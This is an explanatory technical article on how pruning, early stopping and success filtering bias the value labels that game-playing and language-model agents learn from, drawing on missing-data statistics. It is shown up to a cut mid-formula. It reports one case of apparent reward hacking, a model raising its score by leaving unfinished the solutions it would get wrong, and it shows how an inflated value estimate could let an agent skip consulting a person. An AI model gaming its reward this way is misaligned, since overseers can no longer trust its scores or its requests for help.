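# Selection bias in the value labels agents generate from pruned exploration

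## How does an agent label its own states, and where does selection enter?

A value model is a neural network that estimates how well an agent's current situation will turn out. Programs that play Go and chess use one to judge positions. Developers of language-model agents, which take actions such as running code or clicking through a website, now train value models to judge half-finished tasks. The training data usually come from the agent itself, which attempts tasks repeatedly while software converts the results into numbers for the network to match. These attempts are an unrepresentative sample because search procedures drop branches that look bad, and many pipelines are more likely to keep successes than failures. The resulting error in the numbers is a form of selection bias.

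The vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns from the outcomes of its own actions. A *state* is whatever the agent has to go on at a given moment. For a Go program it is the board and its history. For the text-based agent that Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next*, train on household and science tasks, it is the content of the prompt: the goal, the last five observations and actions, the current observation and the options now available. A *policy* is the rule, usually with some randomness in it, by which the agent picks its next action. One attempt from a given state to the end of the task is a *run* (many papers write "rollout"). The *value* of a state is the expected outcome from there under a stated policy. Gao and colleagues give their agent a reward of 1 if it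 completes the task within 40 steps and 0 otherwise, so value reduces to a probability:

$$V^{\pi}(s) = \Pr_{\pi}(\text{success} \mid s)$$

Here $s$ is the state and $\pi$ is the policy. The superscript matters because the value depends on the policy as well as the state. For example, a grandmaster may win nine times in ten from a chess position that a beginner would usually lose.

A state's true value can't be looked up, so training uses a substitute called a *value label*. This is a number that the software computes from the agent's own runs or search and attaches to the state as a training target. The simplest method copies a run's final result onto every state the run passed through. *From Outcomes to Steps* (Liu, Kai and colleagues, 2026) does this with language agents, pairing each stage of an interaction with the interaction's eventual success or failure. Each label is crude, since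 a state with a value of 0.3 is only ever labeled 0 or 1. Training on many labels pulls the prediction toward their average, which is right provided the runs are a fair sample from the policy in question.

The *value model* learns from these labels and then predicts a value for any state, including states that no run has reached, but it has more evidence for some states than for others. Gao and colleagues point out that a critic, as a value model trained alongside a policy is usually called, estimates success probabilities only for states the agent reaches. Liu and colleagues found that, in ordinary training with no search tree to prune, a critic's predictions explained less of the variation in outcomes for states farther from the end of the run.

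### One turn of the loop

Take a coding agent with orders to change the structure of a company's database. Early in the task it can make a copy and test the change there, which puts it in state S, or it can edit the live database directly, which puts it in state R. Let the true probability of finishing the task be 0.8 from S and 0.3 from R, for the agent as its owners will deploy it, with nothing cutting its runs short. The figures are hypothetical. R is a risky state in the sense that failure from it is likely. (The word has another use, for states where failure is rare but ruinous, and a bare success probability hides that kind of risk.)

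In training, the agent first attempts the task many times or searches, which means sampling several candidate actions at a state, following each for a while and returning to the ones that look best. During this process, the software may *prune*, which means stopping a run or ceasing to explore a branch because of what it has observed so far. A test may have failed, the step budget may have run out, or the current value model may have scored the branch poorly. A checker then scores the runs that finished, here by testing whether the database works and still holds its data. The software passes each score back along the run, so a failed edit of the live database gives both R and the starting state before it a label of 0. The value model trains on these labels, then guides the search in the next round, where its scores help decide which branches to prune.

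That last step makes the process a loop. In DeepMind's (2017) account of its Go program AlphaGo Zero, each iteration makes the system slightly stronger, the games it plays against itself improve, and the networks grow more accurate. The same loop can also carry an error forward. If the first round happens to score R too low, the second round visits R less and collects fewer of the labels that could correct the score.

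### Three kinds of loop in use

*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues) describes how AlphaGo Zero learns by playing itself. At every position, the program runs a Monte Carlo tree search of 1,600 simulated continuations, mostly exploring moves that have scored well so far, and then favours the moves that the search tried most often. When the game ends, every position in it receives the result as its label, +1 if the player to move went on to win and −1 if not. The many positions that the search explored but the game never reached receive no outcome label. If the program resigns because the search's estimate drops below a threshold, the label depends on the program's own estimate that the game was lost. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) introduces AlphaZero,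 which extends the loop to chess and shogi and adds a label of 0 for draws.

When a language model solves a problem step by step, each state is a partial solution, and here pruning affects the labels more. *ReST-MCTS* (Zhang, Zhoubian and colleagues, 2024) uses a value model to guide a tree search over maths and science problems, and stops the search as soon as the selected partial solution scores 0.9 or more. The pipeline then deletes branches that never reached a final answer, checks the remaining answers against the known solution, and infers labels from the remaining tree. A step counts as correct if any path through it in the pruned tree reaches the right answer. Only partial solutions on a correct path, or one step off it, receive labels, so a problem that the search never solved should contribute none.

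These labels are not success probabilities in the usual sense, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge. They mix correctness with progress. In the worked example, the three steps of a correct solution earn 0.33, 0.67 and 1, while an incorrect third step earns 0.50 even though no recorded branch from it succeeded. Reading that 0.50 as even odds of success would be a serious mistake.

Each run in an environment takes time and computation, so *QLASS* (Lin, Tang and colleagues, 2025) prunes the agent's exploration. It labels each action taken in a state with a Q-value, which amounts to the value of the next state when the environment is predictable and gives no intermediate reward. The agent first imitates expert demonstrations, then builds a tree of runs for each task. It does not expand runs that end with zero reward, and it starts new branches only early in a run, down to depth three in a simulated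 web shop, six in a text-based science lab and eight in a text-based household. An action's label is its reward plus 0.9 times the highest label among the actions explored after it, so one good branch determines the labels of all the actions above it. Finally, *QLASS* rescales the labels in each tree so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1.

These numbers are hard to defend as estimates of a success rate, but they work as guidance because a label can rank actions well even when it is a poor probability. When the network picked the agent's actions, the average score on unfamiliar household tasks rose from 67.2 to 82.8, compared with 69.4 for keeping the best of six ordinary runs. Lin and colleagues also tried labels that average the final rewards, but labels that take the maximum produced better data for further training.

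*Enhancing Decision-Making for LLM Agents via Step-Level Q-Value Models* (Zhai, Yang and colleagues, 2024) labels each action with the average reward of the runs below it in the search tree, using up to 30 rounds of tree search per task. A run that hits the step limit gets a fixed negative reward, even if it might have succeeded with more steps, and the search stops once a run earns the full reward. The training set pairs each action on the best path with its lowest-scoring alternative and leaves out the rest of the tree. When the resulting model chose among five candidate actions, a small language agent's average reward in the web shop rose from 0.30 to 0.61.

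On held-out pairs, the model preferred the right action 83% of the time in the web shop but only 67% of the time on HotPotQA, a question-answering task over Wikipedia. Zhai and colleagues attribute the lower figure to HotPotQA's all-or-nothing reward and to the early halt. This pruning rule could plausibly weaken the value model, but the link remains an interpretation because their ablations vary the number of search rounds, not the halting rule.

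### Where the sample stops being fair

Selection can spoil a label in three separate ways, and a repair for one may leave the others untouched.

If an agent starts 100 runs from R with no pruning, about 30 succeed and the average label is 0.3. Suppose, for simplicity, that a monitor stops 40 of the 70 failing runs partway and no others. If the pipeline discards the stopped runs, 30 successes remain among 60 finished runs and the average rises to 0.5. The bias comes from which outcomes the pipeline records for a state it labels. Statisticians treat this as a missing-data problem, and filters that favour successful runs after they finish can cause similar bias without stopping any. Wu (2020), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, removed one source of this bias from the Go program KataGo by playing lost games to the end instead of resigning, and gives "cleaner and less biased training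 targets" as one of the reasons.

Suppose instead that after stopping a run, the monitor restores the database from a snapshot and sends the agent back to state S to test on a copy. Of the 40 rescued runs, 32 succeed, so 62 of the 100 runs that passed through R succeed. No outcome is missing, and 0.62 is the correct value of R for an agent with a monitor and a snapshot. Without them, the same agent succeeds from R three times in ten. The label gives R's value under the *behaviour policy*, which produced the data and includes the pruning, but the owners want its value under the *target policy*, which they will deploy.

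This mismatch occurs in both directions. *V-VLAPS* (2026), on simulated robot manipulation, and *KARL* (2026), on language agents, collect labels from a policy acting without search, then use the value model to steer a search. AlphaGo Zero's labels come from games played with search. Silver and colleagues rated the full program at 5,185 Elo points and its bare network, which chooses moves without lookahead, at 3,055, so a label from one may not predict the other's results well. It is less clear how much this gap changes any single label, because both sides search in self-play.

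Even when the pipeline records every outcome and the right policy chooses the actions, most labels come from the states the agent visits most. An agent that already favours S might send 990 of 1,000 runs there and 10 to R. The ten labels at R are unbiased, but their average has a standard error of about 0.14, compared with 0.013 at S. States further on from R, such as a half-applied change with customers still writing to the table, may have no labels, so the network extrapolates their values from states that look similar.

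It is hard to predict how a network will respond to an uneven mix of states. In *V-VLAPS*, the value model could collapse to predicting zero almost everywhere, a pessimistic error, until the developers rebalanced the training data. KataGo corrects one distortion but leaves another. It plays lost games to the end, so their outcomes are real, but it records positions from them with a probability as low as one in ten, so lost positions are scarce in the data. Wu also has the program try an alternative move in 2.5% of positions, to gather data on moves that a full search might overlook, and labels those positions with the search's own win rate.

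*Language Models can Self-Improve at State-Value Estimation for Better Search* (Mendes and Ritter, 2025) doesn't use outcomes to label states. It labels each state with the value model's own highest score among the states that follow, multiplied by a discount. With these labels, no failed run would correct an inflated score for R.

A value model is *overconfident* in a state when its prediction is higher than the true success probability under the target policy. Overconfidence would be expected to cause harm in R. An agent instructed to stop and ask a person whenever its chance of success falls below one half would continue at a predicted 0.62, then fail seven times in ten. Whether selection raises predictions in rarely visited risky states depends partly on how stopped runs are handled. Discarding them raised R's label from 0.3 to 0.5, whereas the fixed penalty in Zhai et al. lowers the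 value assigned to every run that hits the limit, including any that would have recovered. Where there are no labels, the direction of the error depends on which better-known states the network treats as similar to R.

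## Is a pruned run missing data, and of what kind?

When a monitor stops a run partway, the run has no final outcome. Whether that outcome counts as missing data depends on what the owners want the label to measure. For Gao and colleagues' household agent, the 40-step limit is part of the task, so the label of 0 on an unfinished run is a complete observation. If the limit existed only to save computation in training and the deployed agent had no limit, the outcome would be missing, because the run would have gone on to succeed or fail and nobody knows which.

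Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Off-Policy Evaluation Under Nonignorable Missing Data*, take the second view. Off-policy evaluation estimates a target policy's value from a behaviour policy's data, and they ask what the target policy would be worth if nothing had cut the runs short. They object to the common shortcut of giving a cut run a large negative reward, such as −10 or −100, because the estimated values then depend on the size of the penalty. Zhai and colleagues' fixed penalty for hitting the step limit is an example of this shortcut. The owners of the database agent will deploy it without a monitor, so they must also ask what each stopped run from R would have been worth if it had continued.

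### Rubin's conditions

In *Missing at Random*, the statistician Rubin (1973) observed that most articles on missing values assumed the gaps were "missing at random" and ignored what caused them. His published account, *Inference and Missing Data* (1976), set out when ignoring the cause is legitimate. Data are missing at random if, given the recorded values, the probability of the gaps that occurred does not depend on the missing values.

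In the simplest case, the monitor decides once per run, at a checkpoint, whether to prune it. For all runs from a given state, let $H$ be everything the pipeline has recorded about a run by the checkpoint, let $Y$ be the outcome the run has or would have had (1 for success, 0 for failure), and let $K$ be 1 if the run continues to its outcome and enters the data. The chance that $K=1$ is the *keep probability*, which statisticians call the propensity.

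- **Missing completely at random:** $P(K=1\mid H,Y)=P(K=1)$. Every run has the same keep probability.
- **Missing at random:** $P(K=1\mid H,Y)=P(K=1\mid H)$. The keep probability may vary with the record, but among runs with the same record it doesn't vary with the outcome.
- **Missing not at random:** $P(K=1\mid H,Y)\neq P(K=1\mid H)$. Runs with identical records have different keep probabilities depending on how they would have ended.

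Real monitors usually decide at every step whether to prune a run. *On Testability and Goodness of Fit Tests in Missing Data Models* (2022) describes the condition for this case, sequential missingness at random, under which the chance that a value is missing at each step depends only on values already observed.

According to *What Is Meant by "Missing at Random"?* (Seaman, Galati and colleagues, 2013), Rubin's 1976 paper never mentions "missing completely at random", although textbook accounts such as *Concepts of MCAR, MAR and MNAR* credit Rubin's paper with all three categories. Rubin's paper has a separate condition, that the recorded data are "observed at random", which together with "missing at random" amounts to a form of complete randomness.

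Rubin asked when an analyst can ignore the process that caused the gaps and still reach correct conclusions. The answer depends on the method. Likelihood methods, including Bayesian ones, compare hypotheses by the probability each gives to the recorded data. They can ignore the process if the data are missing at random and the parameters governing the gaps are "distinct" from those governing the outcomes, meaning that no value of one set rules out values of the other. Methods that rely on how a statistic varies from sample to sample need the data to be observed at random as well as missing at random. The average outcome of the kept runs is such a statistic, so a pipeline that uses it as a label can go wrong even when its data are missing at random, as in the example below.

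Seaman and colleagues also found that the literature uses "missing at random" in two senses. Rubin's definition requires the condition to hold only for the gaps that occurred, while most later authors require it to hold for every pattern of gaps that could have occurred. If an engineer stops runs on unrecorded but well-founded hunches and happens to stop none today, today's data have no gaps and meet Rubin's definition. Tomorrow's data may not, so a pipeline that collects data repeatedly needs the stricter definition.

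The training loop does not by itself breach the distinctness condition, even though a value model that learned from earlier outcomes decides which runs to prune. The earlier outcomes are on record, and given those records, the pruning rule has no further connection with the true success rates.

### Pruning rules in Rubin's terms

If a scheduler stops one run in five at random to free computing time, the outcomes are missing completely at random, so the labels become noisier but remain unbiased. A length cutoff does not produce data missing completely at random, because runs still going at step 40 tend to differ from runs that finished at step 12. If the pipeline records run lengths, the data are missing at random, but a cutoff at step 40 leaves no recorded outcomes for runs that need 50 steps.

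A rule might stop a run when the value model scores it below 0.2. The outcome hasn't happened yet, so the rule can depend only on features of the run that predict it. If the pipeline stores the score, or the full state from which the value model computed it, the data are missing at random. If it stores only a summary that leaves out some of those features, the same rule can leave data missing not at random. The category depends on both the pruning rule and what the pipeline records, so changing the logging alone can change it.

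Crashes and time-outs could produce any kind of missing data. A power failure is as likely to stop a good run as a bad one. A time-out that occurs because the agent's edit locked the customer table is more likely in a run that was going to fail, and the agent's log may contain no trace of the lock. An engineer who stops a run after customers complain of vanishing orders also acts on information outside the record. Data lost to this kind of time-out or to the engineer's decision are missing not at random. The same is true when a success filter deletes finished failures without a trace, because the probability of keeping a run then depends on the outcome itself.

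The National Academies' *The Prevention and Treatment of Missing Data in Clinical Trials* (2010) recommends documenting the reason for every missing observation, because the reason helps analysts choose sensible assumptions. An agent pipeline can do the same by logging which rule stopped each run and the rule's inputs. An adjustment also requires records of the finished runs, because the analyst has to know which of them drew complaints to compare runs that drew complaints with each other.

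Predictable environments make this easier. Wang and colleagues point out that if the current state and action fully determine the next state, then missingness that depends on the next state depends only on recorded facts. A command run on an isolated copy of the database comes close to meeting this condition if the log holds the whole state, but a command run on the live database does not, because customers are also writing to it.

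### The size of the error

For runs from a single state, the gap between the average kept outcome and the true mean has an exact expression. The average outcome among kept runs is $E[KY]/P(K=1)$, since $KY$ equals 1 only for a run that is both kept and successful. Subtracting the true mean gives

$$E[Y\mid K=1]-E[Y]=\frac{E[KY]-E[K]\,E[Y]}{P(K=1)}=\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(K,Y)}{P(K=1)}.$$

When successful runs are more likely to survive pruning, the covariance is positive and the label is too high. In the earlier example, 70 of 100 runs were failing and the monitor stopped 40 of them, so $E[KY]$ is 0.3 and $P(K=1)$ is 0.6. The covariance is 0.3 − 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.12, and dividing it by 0.6 gives the label's error of 0.2.

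Survey statisticians use the same identity in another form, which *Big data, big problems* (2021) traces to Meng (2018). Write $f$ for the share of runs kept, $\sigma_Y$ for the standard deviation of the outcome and $\rho$ for the correlation between being kept and succeeding. The standard deviation of $K$ is $\sqrt{f(1-f)}$, so

$$\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(K,Y)}{P(K=1)}=\rho\,\sqrt{\frac{1-f}{f}}\;\sigma_Y.$$

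This formula depends on the number of runs only through the share kept, so if a developer doubles the attempts and prunes in the same way, the error doesn't change. *Exploring the big data paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* (2023) makes a similar point about surveys of COVID-19 vaccination, where a very large sample doesn't guarantee an accurate answer if responding is correlated with being vaccinated.

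Heavy pruning also magnifies weak correlations. Suppose R has a value of 0.3, a search finishes only 1% of the branches it starts from R, and the correlation between finishing and succeeding is 0.05. The middle factor is then about 9.9, and the standard deviation for a 0.3 success rate is 0.46. Multiplying the three factors gives an error of 0.23, so R's average label is 0.53 instead of 0.3.

The survey researchers could calculate $\rho$ because official vaccination counts gave them the true mean, but a developer has no such count for runs that never finished.

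### A warning on half the runs

Let R's true value be 0.3 as before, and suppose that half the runs from R produce a warning, such as a failed integrity check, soon after the edit. Runs with the warning succeed 10% of the time and runs without it succeed 50% of the time, which averages to 0.3. The monitor stops 80% of the warned runs, chosen at random, and lets all the others continue. With 1,000 runs, the expected counts are as follows.

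| Runs from R | Started | Kept | Successes among kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| With warning | 500 | 100 | 10 |
| Without warning | 500 | 500 | 250 |
| All | 1,000 | 600 | 260 |

The kept runs average 260/600, or 0.43. Yet these data are missing at random, because the lottery keeps each warned run with probability 0.2 whether it would succeed or fail, and all the other runs are kept.

The trouble is that the label belongs to R, and R comes before the warning. Of the 300 runs that would have succeeded, 260 survive, a keep probability of 0.87. Of the 700 that would have failed, 340 survive, or 0.49. Given the whole record the pruning has nothing to do with the outcome, but given only the state being labeled it has a great deal to do with it. Splitting the covariance by the warning $W$ makes this explicit:

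$$\mathrm{Cov}(K,Y)=E\big[\mathrm{Cov}(K,Y\mid W)\big]+\mathrm{Cov}\big(E[K\mid W],\,E[Y\mid W]\big).$$

The first term is zero when data are missing at random. The second term remains because the group with the lower success rate also has the lower keep probability. It equals 0.08 here, and dividing by 0.6 gives the error of 0.13. A state reached just after the warning gets a correct average label of 0.1, but the average labels for R and the states before it are too high.

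Averaging within each group first corrects the bias. The warned runs average 0.1 and the others 0.5. Each group made up half of the runs that started, so R's value is 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.3. This calculation requires a record of all 500 runs that produced a warning, including the 400 the pipeline stopped. If the pipeline deletes the stopped runs, the warned group seems to make up only a sixth of the total, and the weighted average is again 0.43.

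Now suppose the monitor stops every warned run. The 500 survivors average 0.5. The data are still missing at random, because whether a run is stopped depends only on the recorded warning, but no adjustment to them can recover 0.3. They lack *coverage* (also known as positivity or overlap), the condition that every kind of run has a keep probability above zero. Since no warned run has an outcome, the success rate of warned runs could be anything from 0 to 1, which puts R's value anywhere from 0.25 to 0.75.

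This is consistent with Rubin's theorem, which guarantees that a likelihood analysis does no worse by ignoring the pruning than by modeling it. The correct likelihood contains no term for the success rate of warned runs. A Bayesian analyst would therefore keep their initial belief about that rate, and a value network would estimate it by extrapolating from other states. Hard thresholds are common in pruning, so in practice lost coverage may be a bigger obstacle than missingness that depends on unrecorded facts.

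### Runs that drop out for good

Wang and colleagues study what happens to value estimates when logged runs drop out partway and never return, a pattern called monotone missingness. If a run drops out after an action, the log is missing the reward and next state that would have followed, along with everything later. They assume that the next step depends on the history only through the current state and action, and that the chance of dropping out depends only on the current state and action and on the reward and state that come next.

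They use the Bellman equation instead of averaging the outcomes of finished runs. The equation sets the value of taking an action in a state equal to the expected immediate reward plus the discounted value of the state that follows. Their complete-case estimator fits this equation to every step whose reward and next state were recorded, with no correction for the missing ones. They prove that it converges to the true value when the data are missing at random, and that it can be biased when they are not. The proof relies on the fact that, at the true values, the two sides of the equation differ by zero on average for any given state and action. If dropout is unrelated to what comes next once the state and action are known, that average stays zero when some steps are deleted.

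This result is consistent with the 0.43 above because the two concern different ways of computing a label. The log contains the first step of all 1,000 runs from R, including the stopped ones, and half of those steps lead to a warned state. The value estimated from the kept runs is 0.1 for that state and 0.5 for the unwarned state, so fitting one step at a time gives R the correct value of 0.3. Copying final results back along finished runs, as Liu and colleagues do, is not guaranteed to give the correct value when runs have been pruned. The one-step method isn't either if the pipeline discards the early steps of stopped runs, or if no warned run ever continues.

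The contents of the state also matter. For Gao and colleagues' agent, a warning from six observations back would be in the log but no longer in the state. If that warning influenced both the pruning and the outcome, the one-step estimate could be wrong again. Wang and colleagues suggest adding such information to the state.

For data missing not at random, they weight each recorded step by the inverse of its estimated keep probability. They identify this probability using a "shadow variable", a recorded quantity that helps predict the outcome but is otherwise unrelated to dropout. The estimator's guarantee requires a correct dropout model and, again, coverage, meaning that keep probabilities stay above some positive minimum.

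In their simulations the state is a pair of numbers, there are two actions, and larger rewards make dropout more likely. They repeated each experiment 250 times. With 1,000 runs of at most 10 steps, the uncorrected estimate had an average error of −0.03 when dropout depended on the last recorded reward, and −0.61 when it depended on the next reward. In the second case the nominal 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only 82% of the time. With half as many runs, the average error was almost the same, −0.60, but coverage was higher, at 90%, because the intervals were wider. With 1,000 runs, reweighting brought the average error to between −0.02 and 0.00 and coverage back to 93–94%.

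The hospital data follow intensive-care patients with sepsis in four-hour steps for 48 hours. About 72% of the patients lack a complete record because of early discharge or death. The analysis excludes the deaths and treats discharge as missing not at random, since doctors discharge patients based on their current condition. Reweighting raised the estimated value of all four treatment policies, as one would expect if healthier patients leave early. But the increases were only 0.02 to 0.11, against standard errors of 0.33 to 0.61, and nobody knows the true values.

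The study took 4,490 complete patient records and used an artificial dropout rule to delete the later parts of some, so that the correct answer would be known. One policy imitates the doctors' decisions, and reinforcement-learning algorithms produced the other three.

| Treatment policy | Complete records | After dropout, uncorrected | After dropout, reweighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors' behaviour | 1.075 | 0.504 | 0.988 |
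| DQN | 2.160 | 1.437 | 2.227 |
| Dueling DQN | 2.368 | 1.672 | 2.450 |
| BCQ | 2.085 | 1.403 | 2.147 |

The reweighted figures are close to the complete-record ones, but the test was an easy one. Wang and colleagues fitted a dropout model that uses the same four clinical cues as the rule that deleted the data, and with standard errors of roughly 0.5 to 0.8 after dropout, the confidence intervals overlap heavily. The patient's state is also a list of 14 measurements, which is very different from a language agent's prompt, and they caution that their inference method can't handle states with too many dimensions.

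In both the simulation and the hospital, the good runs disappear, so the uncorrected values are too low. Pruning that mostly removes failures reverses the sign of the covariance and biases the values upward.

### Why the recorded data can't show which kind applies

Suppose a developer has only a log of 1,000 runs from R, with 260 successes, 340 failures and 400 blanks. If the stops were random, the 400 would have succeeded at the same rate as the rest, and R's value is 0.43. If only 40 of them would have succeeded, it is 0.30. If none would have, it is 0.26. All three cases produce the same log, so no statistical test on the log can distinguish them.

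*Graphical Models for Processing Missing Data* (2018) gives the general form of the argument. If an analyst assumes that a variable is missing at random and fills in its distribution on that basis, checking the result against the assumption will always show agreement, by construction. Any data with that variable partly recorded are compatible with the model.

If the log also records warnings, and 80% of warned runs are blank while none of the others are, the stops weren't completely random. But the log still doesn't show how the stopped runs were chosen from the warned ones. The monitor may have chosen them at random, or an engineer may have picked the runs that looked hopeless, and the log would look the same either way.

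Wang and colleagues therefore advise justifying the choice of category from knowledge of the setting. Agent developers are better placed to do this than doctors or pollsters, because they often wrote the rule that created the gaps. If the monitor's code reads only logged quantities and a random-number generator, the data are missing at random by design, and no test is needed. Developers can also use the code to establish coverage or to find that a threshold has destroyed it. Reading the code doesn't help when a run ended because of an engineer's hunch or a crash whose cause nobody traced.

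### Missing information that leaves the decision unchanged

Inaccurate values can still rank an agent's options correctly, as with the *QLASS* labels. Bleile (2025), in *A Framework of Decision-relevant observability*, builds on this by defining missing information as *relatively ignorable* for an estimator if removing it leaves the estimator's expected value the same. Informally, the best action is the same with or without the information. Bleile argues that Q-learning, a standard method for learning the values of actions, still converges to the right policy when the missing parts of the state are relatively ignorable.

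The demonstration uses a two-by-two grid where the agent sees its position but not a hidden "mode". The agent's average return is 9.79 when the mode has no effect, and falls to 7.06 when one of the modes reverses the controls. The experiment shows that missing state information can matter but doesn't always. However, the harmless case is very easy, because position fully describes the state when the mode has no effect, so ordinary theory already predicts success.

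The hospital figures give the idea some support. Dropout lowered all four uncorrected values by 0.57 to 0.72 but left the policies in the same order, so someone who only wanted the best policy would have picked the right one.

It is much less reassuring about pruned runs. In the running example, stopping all the warned runs raises R's label from 0.3 to 0.5, and the agent still prefers S at 0.8. But if there were a third option with a true value of 0.4 and no pruning, R would rank above it with a label of 0.5, or even 0.43 if only 80% of warned runs were stopped. Rankings stay the same when the errors are about equal across options, but a monitor that mainly stops runs from risky states makes them unequal. Even a correct ranking doesn't help an agent whose rule for consulting a person depends on the value itself.

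Bleile's theorem on missing rewards doesn't avoid this problem. It still requires that, given the recorded state and action, whether a reward is missing doesn't depend on its size, and that every recorded state-action pair has a keep probability above a positive minimum.

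## What happens to a label when failing runs are stopped early?

A run that is stopped early has no observed outcome. The pipeline can drop the run, record it as a failure, or record a predicted outcome.

Suppose the monitor stops 60% of the runs from R that would fail and, because some warning signs are false alarms, 10% of those that would succeed. R's true value is 0.30, so of 100 runs, 30 would succeed and 70 would fail. The monitor stops 3 of the 30 and 42 of the 70, leaving 27 successes and 28 failures. If the pipeline drops the 45 stopped runs, R's label is 27/55, or 0.49, which is 0.19 too high. If it records them as failures, the label is 27/100, or 0.27, which is 0.03 too low.

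Recording a prediction means giving each stopped run an estimated probability of success. If those estimates average $m$, the label is

$$0.27 + 0.45\,m.$$

Of the 45 stopped runs, 3 would have succeeded, so the correct $m$ is 0.067, which gives a label of 0.30. Setting $m$ to 0 is the same as recording every stopped run as a failure. Setting it to 0.49, the success rate among finished runs, gives a label of 0.49, the same as dropping the stopped runs. A predictor trained only on finished runs makes this same error if it can't tell stopped runs from finished ones.

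If the monitor stops the same shares of failing and successful runs from the safer state S, the labels are as follows.

| Treatment of stopped runs | R (true value 0.30) | S (true value 0.80) |
|---|---|---|
| Drop them | 0.49 | 0.90 |
| Record failures | 0.27 | 0.72 |
| Record predictions that are right on average | 0.30 | 0.80 |

Recording stopped runs as failures lowers every label by 10%, because one in ten successes becomes a failure. Dropping stopped runs multiplies the odds of success by 2.25, because a successful run is 2.25 times as likely as a failing one to survive the monitor. The relative error from dropping is largest where success is rare, so a state with a true value of 0.05 gets a label of 0.11. Under the earlier rule, where the agent asks a person if the label is below 0.5, dropping lets it continue without asking from any state with a true value above 0.31, while recording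 failures makes it ask unless the true value is at least 0.56.

### Cut-offs that count as endings

Reinforcement-learning researchers met this problem earlier, with time limits. Developers often end a training run after a fixed number of steps so the agent can start again somewhere else. In *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017) distinguish limits that belong to the task from limits that exist only to help training. They call it a common mistake to treat a training-only limit as a real ending, because the value then leaves out everything that would have happened afterwards.

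Their remedy is to put the value model's own prediction in place of the missing future, which is known as bootstrapping. For a single step, the training target becomes

$$y=\begin{cases} r & \text{if the task really ended}\\ r+\gamma\,\hat v(s') & \text{otherwise, including at a time limit}\end{cases}$$

where $r$ is the reward for the step, $\gamma$ is the discount on future rewards and $\hat v(s')$ is the predicted value of the next state.

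In one test, an agent moves around a small grid with a prize of 50 in one corner and 20 in another. Each move costs 1, and each run ends after three steps. An agent that treats the cut-off as an ending learns to head for the nearer prize, while one that bootstraps learns to head for the larger prize. In another test, a simulated one-legged robot trained on runs of 200 steps learned to hop for at least a million steps. *Learning to Locomote* (2020) also reports significant improvements from bootstrapping at time limits, especially for simulated bodies that often reach the limit.

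Stopping a run early makes its value label too low if the missing steps would have brought rewards, and too high if they would mostly have brought penalties.

As Pardo and colleagues note, bootstrapping needs reliable predictions at the states where runs stop. *An Approximate Ascent Approach To Prove Convergence of PPO* (2026) shows formally that estimates of how much an action helps remain unbiased after a fixed cut-off if they use the policy's true value function. In practice, the pipeline has only a learned estimate of that function, and pruning removes the outcomes that would have improved it.

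When a monitor stops runs, filling in their outcomes with the true value function may not correct the label, because the prediction has to be right for the stopped runs in particular. Suppose an engineer stops the 45 runs because of unlogged customer complaints. The true value of the logged state is 0.30, but filling in 0.30 for every stopped run gives a label of about 0.41, because the stopped runs were much worse than average.

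ByteDance's *Truncated Proximal Policy Optimization* (2025) avoids the problem by pausing runs instead of abandoning them. It generates long mathematical solutions in windows of about 8,000 tokens (words or parts of words) and resumes unfinished ones in the next round. The policy learns from unfinished solutions using the value model's estimates, but the value model trains only on finished solutions, using their real outcomes. The method cut training time by 60% and scored 62% on the 2024 AIME, a difficult American school mathematics competition. The labels have a smaller flaw, since the policy changes between rounds and one solution may come from several versions of it.

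### Dropping stopped runs

Many language-model pipelines use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which has no value model. It runs the agent several times on each task and compares each run's reward with the group's average. That average works as a value label for the starting state, so early stopping can distort it in the same ways.

*Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) compares recording cut-off solutions as failures with dropping them. The engineers trained a language model on mathematics with a limit of about 8,000 tokens, which in one run initially cut off about 40% of solutions. When they recorded cut-off solutions as failures, the model learned to finish more often and its overall accuracy rose. When they dropped those solutions, accuracy among finished solutions rose, but overall accuracy fell and the share of unfinished solutions kept growing. The report describes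 this as apparent "reward hacking", meaning the model raised its score without getting better at the task.

The arithmetic for R shows how this can happen. If unfinished runs count as failures, the label is 0.27, which is the share of runs that finish, 0.55, times the success rate among them, 0.49. Dropping the unfinished runs leaves only the success rate, so an agent can raise its average by failing to finish the cases it would get wrong. The harm was limited in this experiment. With room for 32,000 tokens, where the limit rarely matters, the models reached the same accuracy whichever treatment the engineers had used.

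Some developers distort the average on purpose, because GRPO learns most from groups that contain both successes and failures. In *Prune as You Generate*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) train a small predictor to judge each solution after 512 tokens, then drop about half of the solutions to bring each group closer to an even split between successes and failures. The predictor is right about 80% of the time. For a model with 4 billion parameters, the average success rate within groups was 0.40, compared with 0.32 with random pruning. For a model with 1 billion, it was 0.23, compared with 0.14.

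Random pruning leaves a group's expected average unchanged, so these figures are some of the most direct evidence that selective pruning inflates labels. They probably overstate the effect, because each method trained its own model and the models trained with selective pruning also became better at mathematics.

*Selective Rollout* (Zhai and Wang, 2026) drops whole groups of runs. It compares the eight runs in a group after ten steps of a household task and stops them all if they have taken nearly the same actions, on the theory that they will end the same way. In a test on 100 groups, it dropped 7 of the 14 in which every run succeeded, 10 of the 25 in which every run failed, and 4 of the 61 with mixed results. So 17 of the 21 dropped groups had uniform outcomes, as did 19 of the 20 dropped in a fresh test.

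GRPO learns nothing from a group whose runs all have the same outcome, so dropping that group doesn't affect the policy. But a value model trained on the remaining groups would be learning from a slightly distorted sample. If those rates held in every state, a state with a true value of 0.1 would be labeled about 0.12, and one with a true value of 0.9 about 0.87. Zhai and Wang also leave the dropped groups out of their chart of training rewards. Most successes on these tasks come between steps 15 and 25, so counting runs stopped at step 10 as zeros would have biased the average downward.

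### Recording stopped runs as failures

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *ESPO*, use the failure treatment on mathematics problems. They train language models with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a standard method that does have a value model, and stop a solution when it strays too far from what the language model itself considered likely. For each new token, the software measures the gap between the log-probability of the most likely token and that of the token actually chosen:

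$$g_t=\max_a \log \pi(a\mid s_t)-\log \pi(a_t\mid s_t).$$

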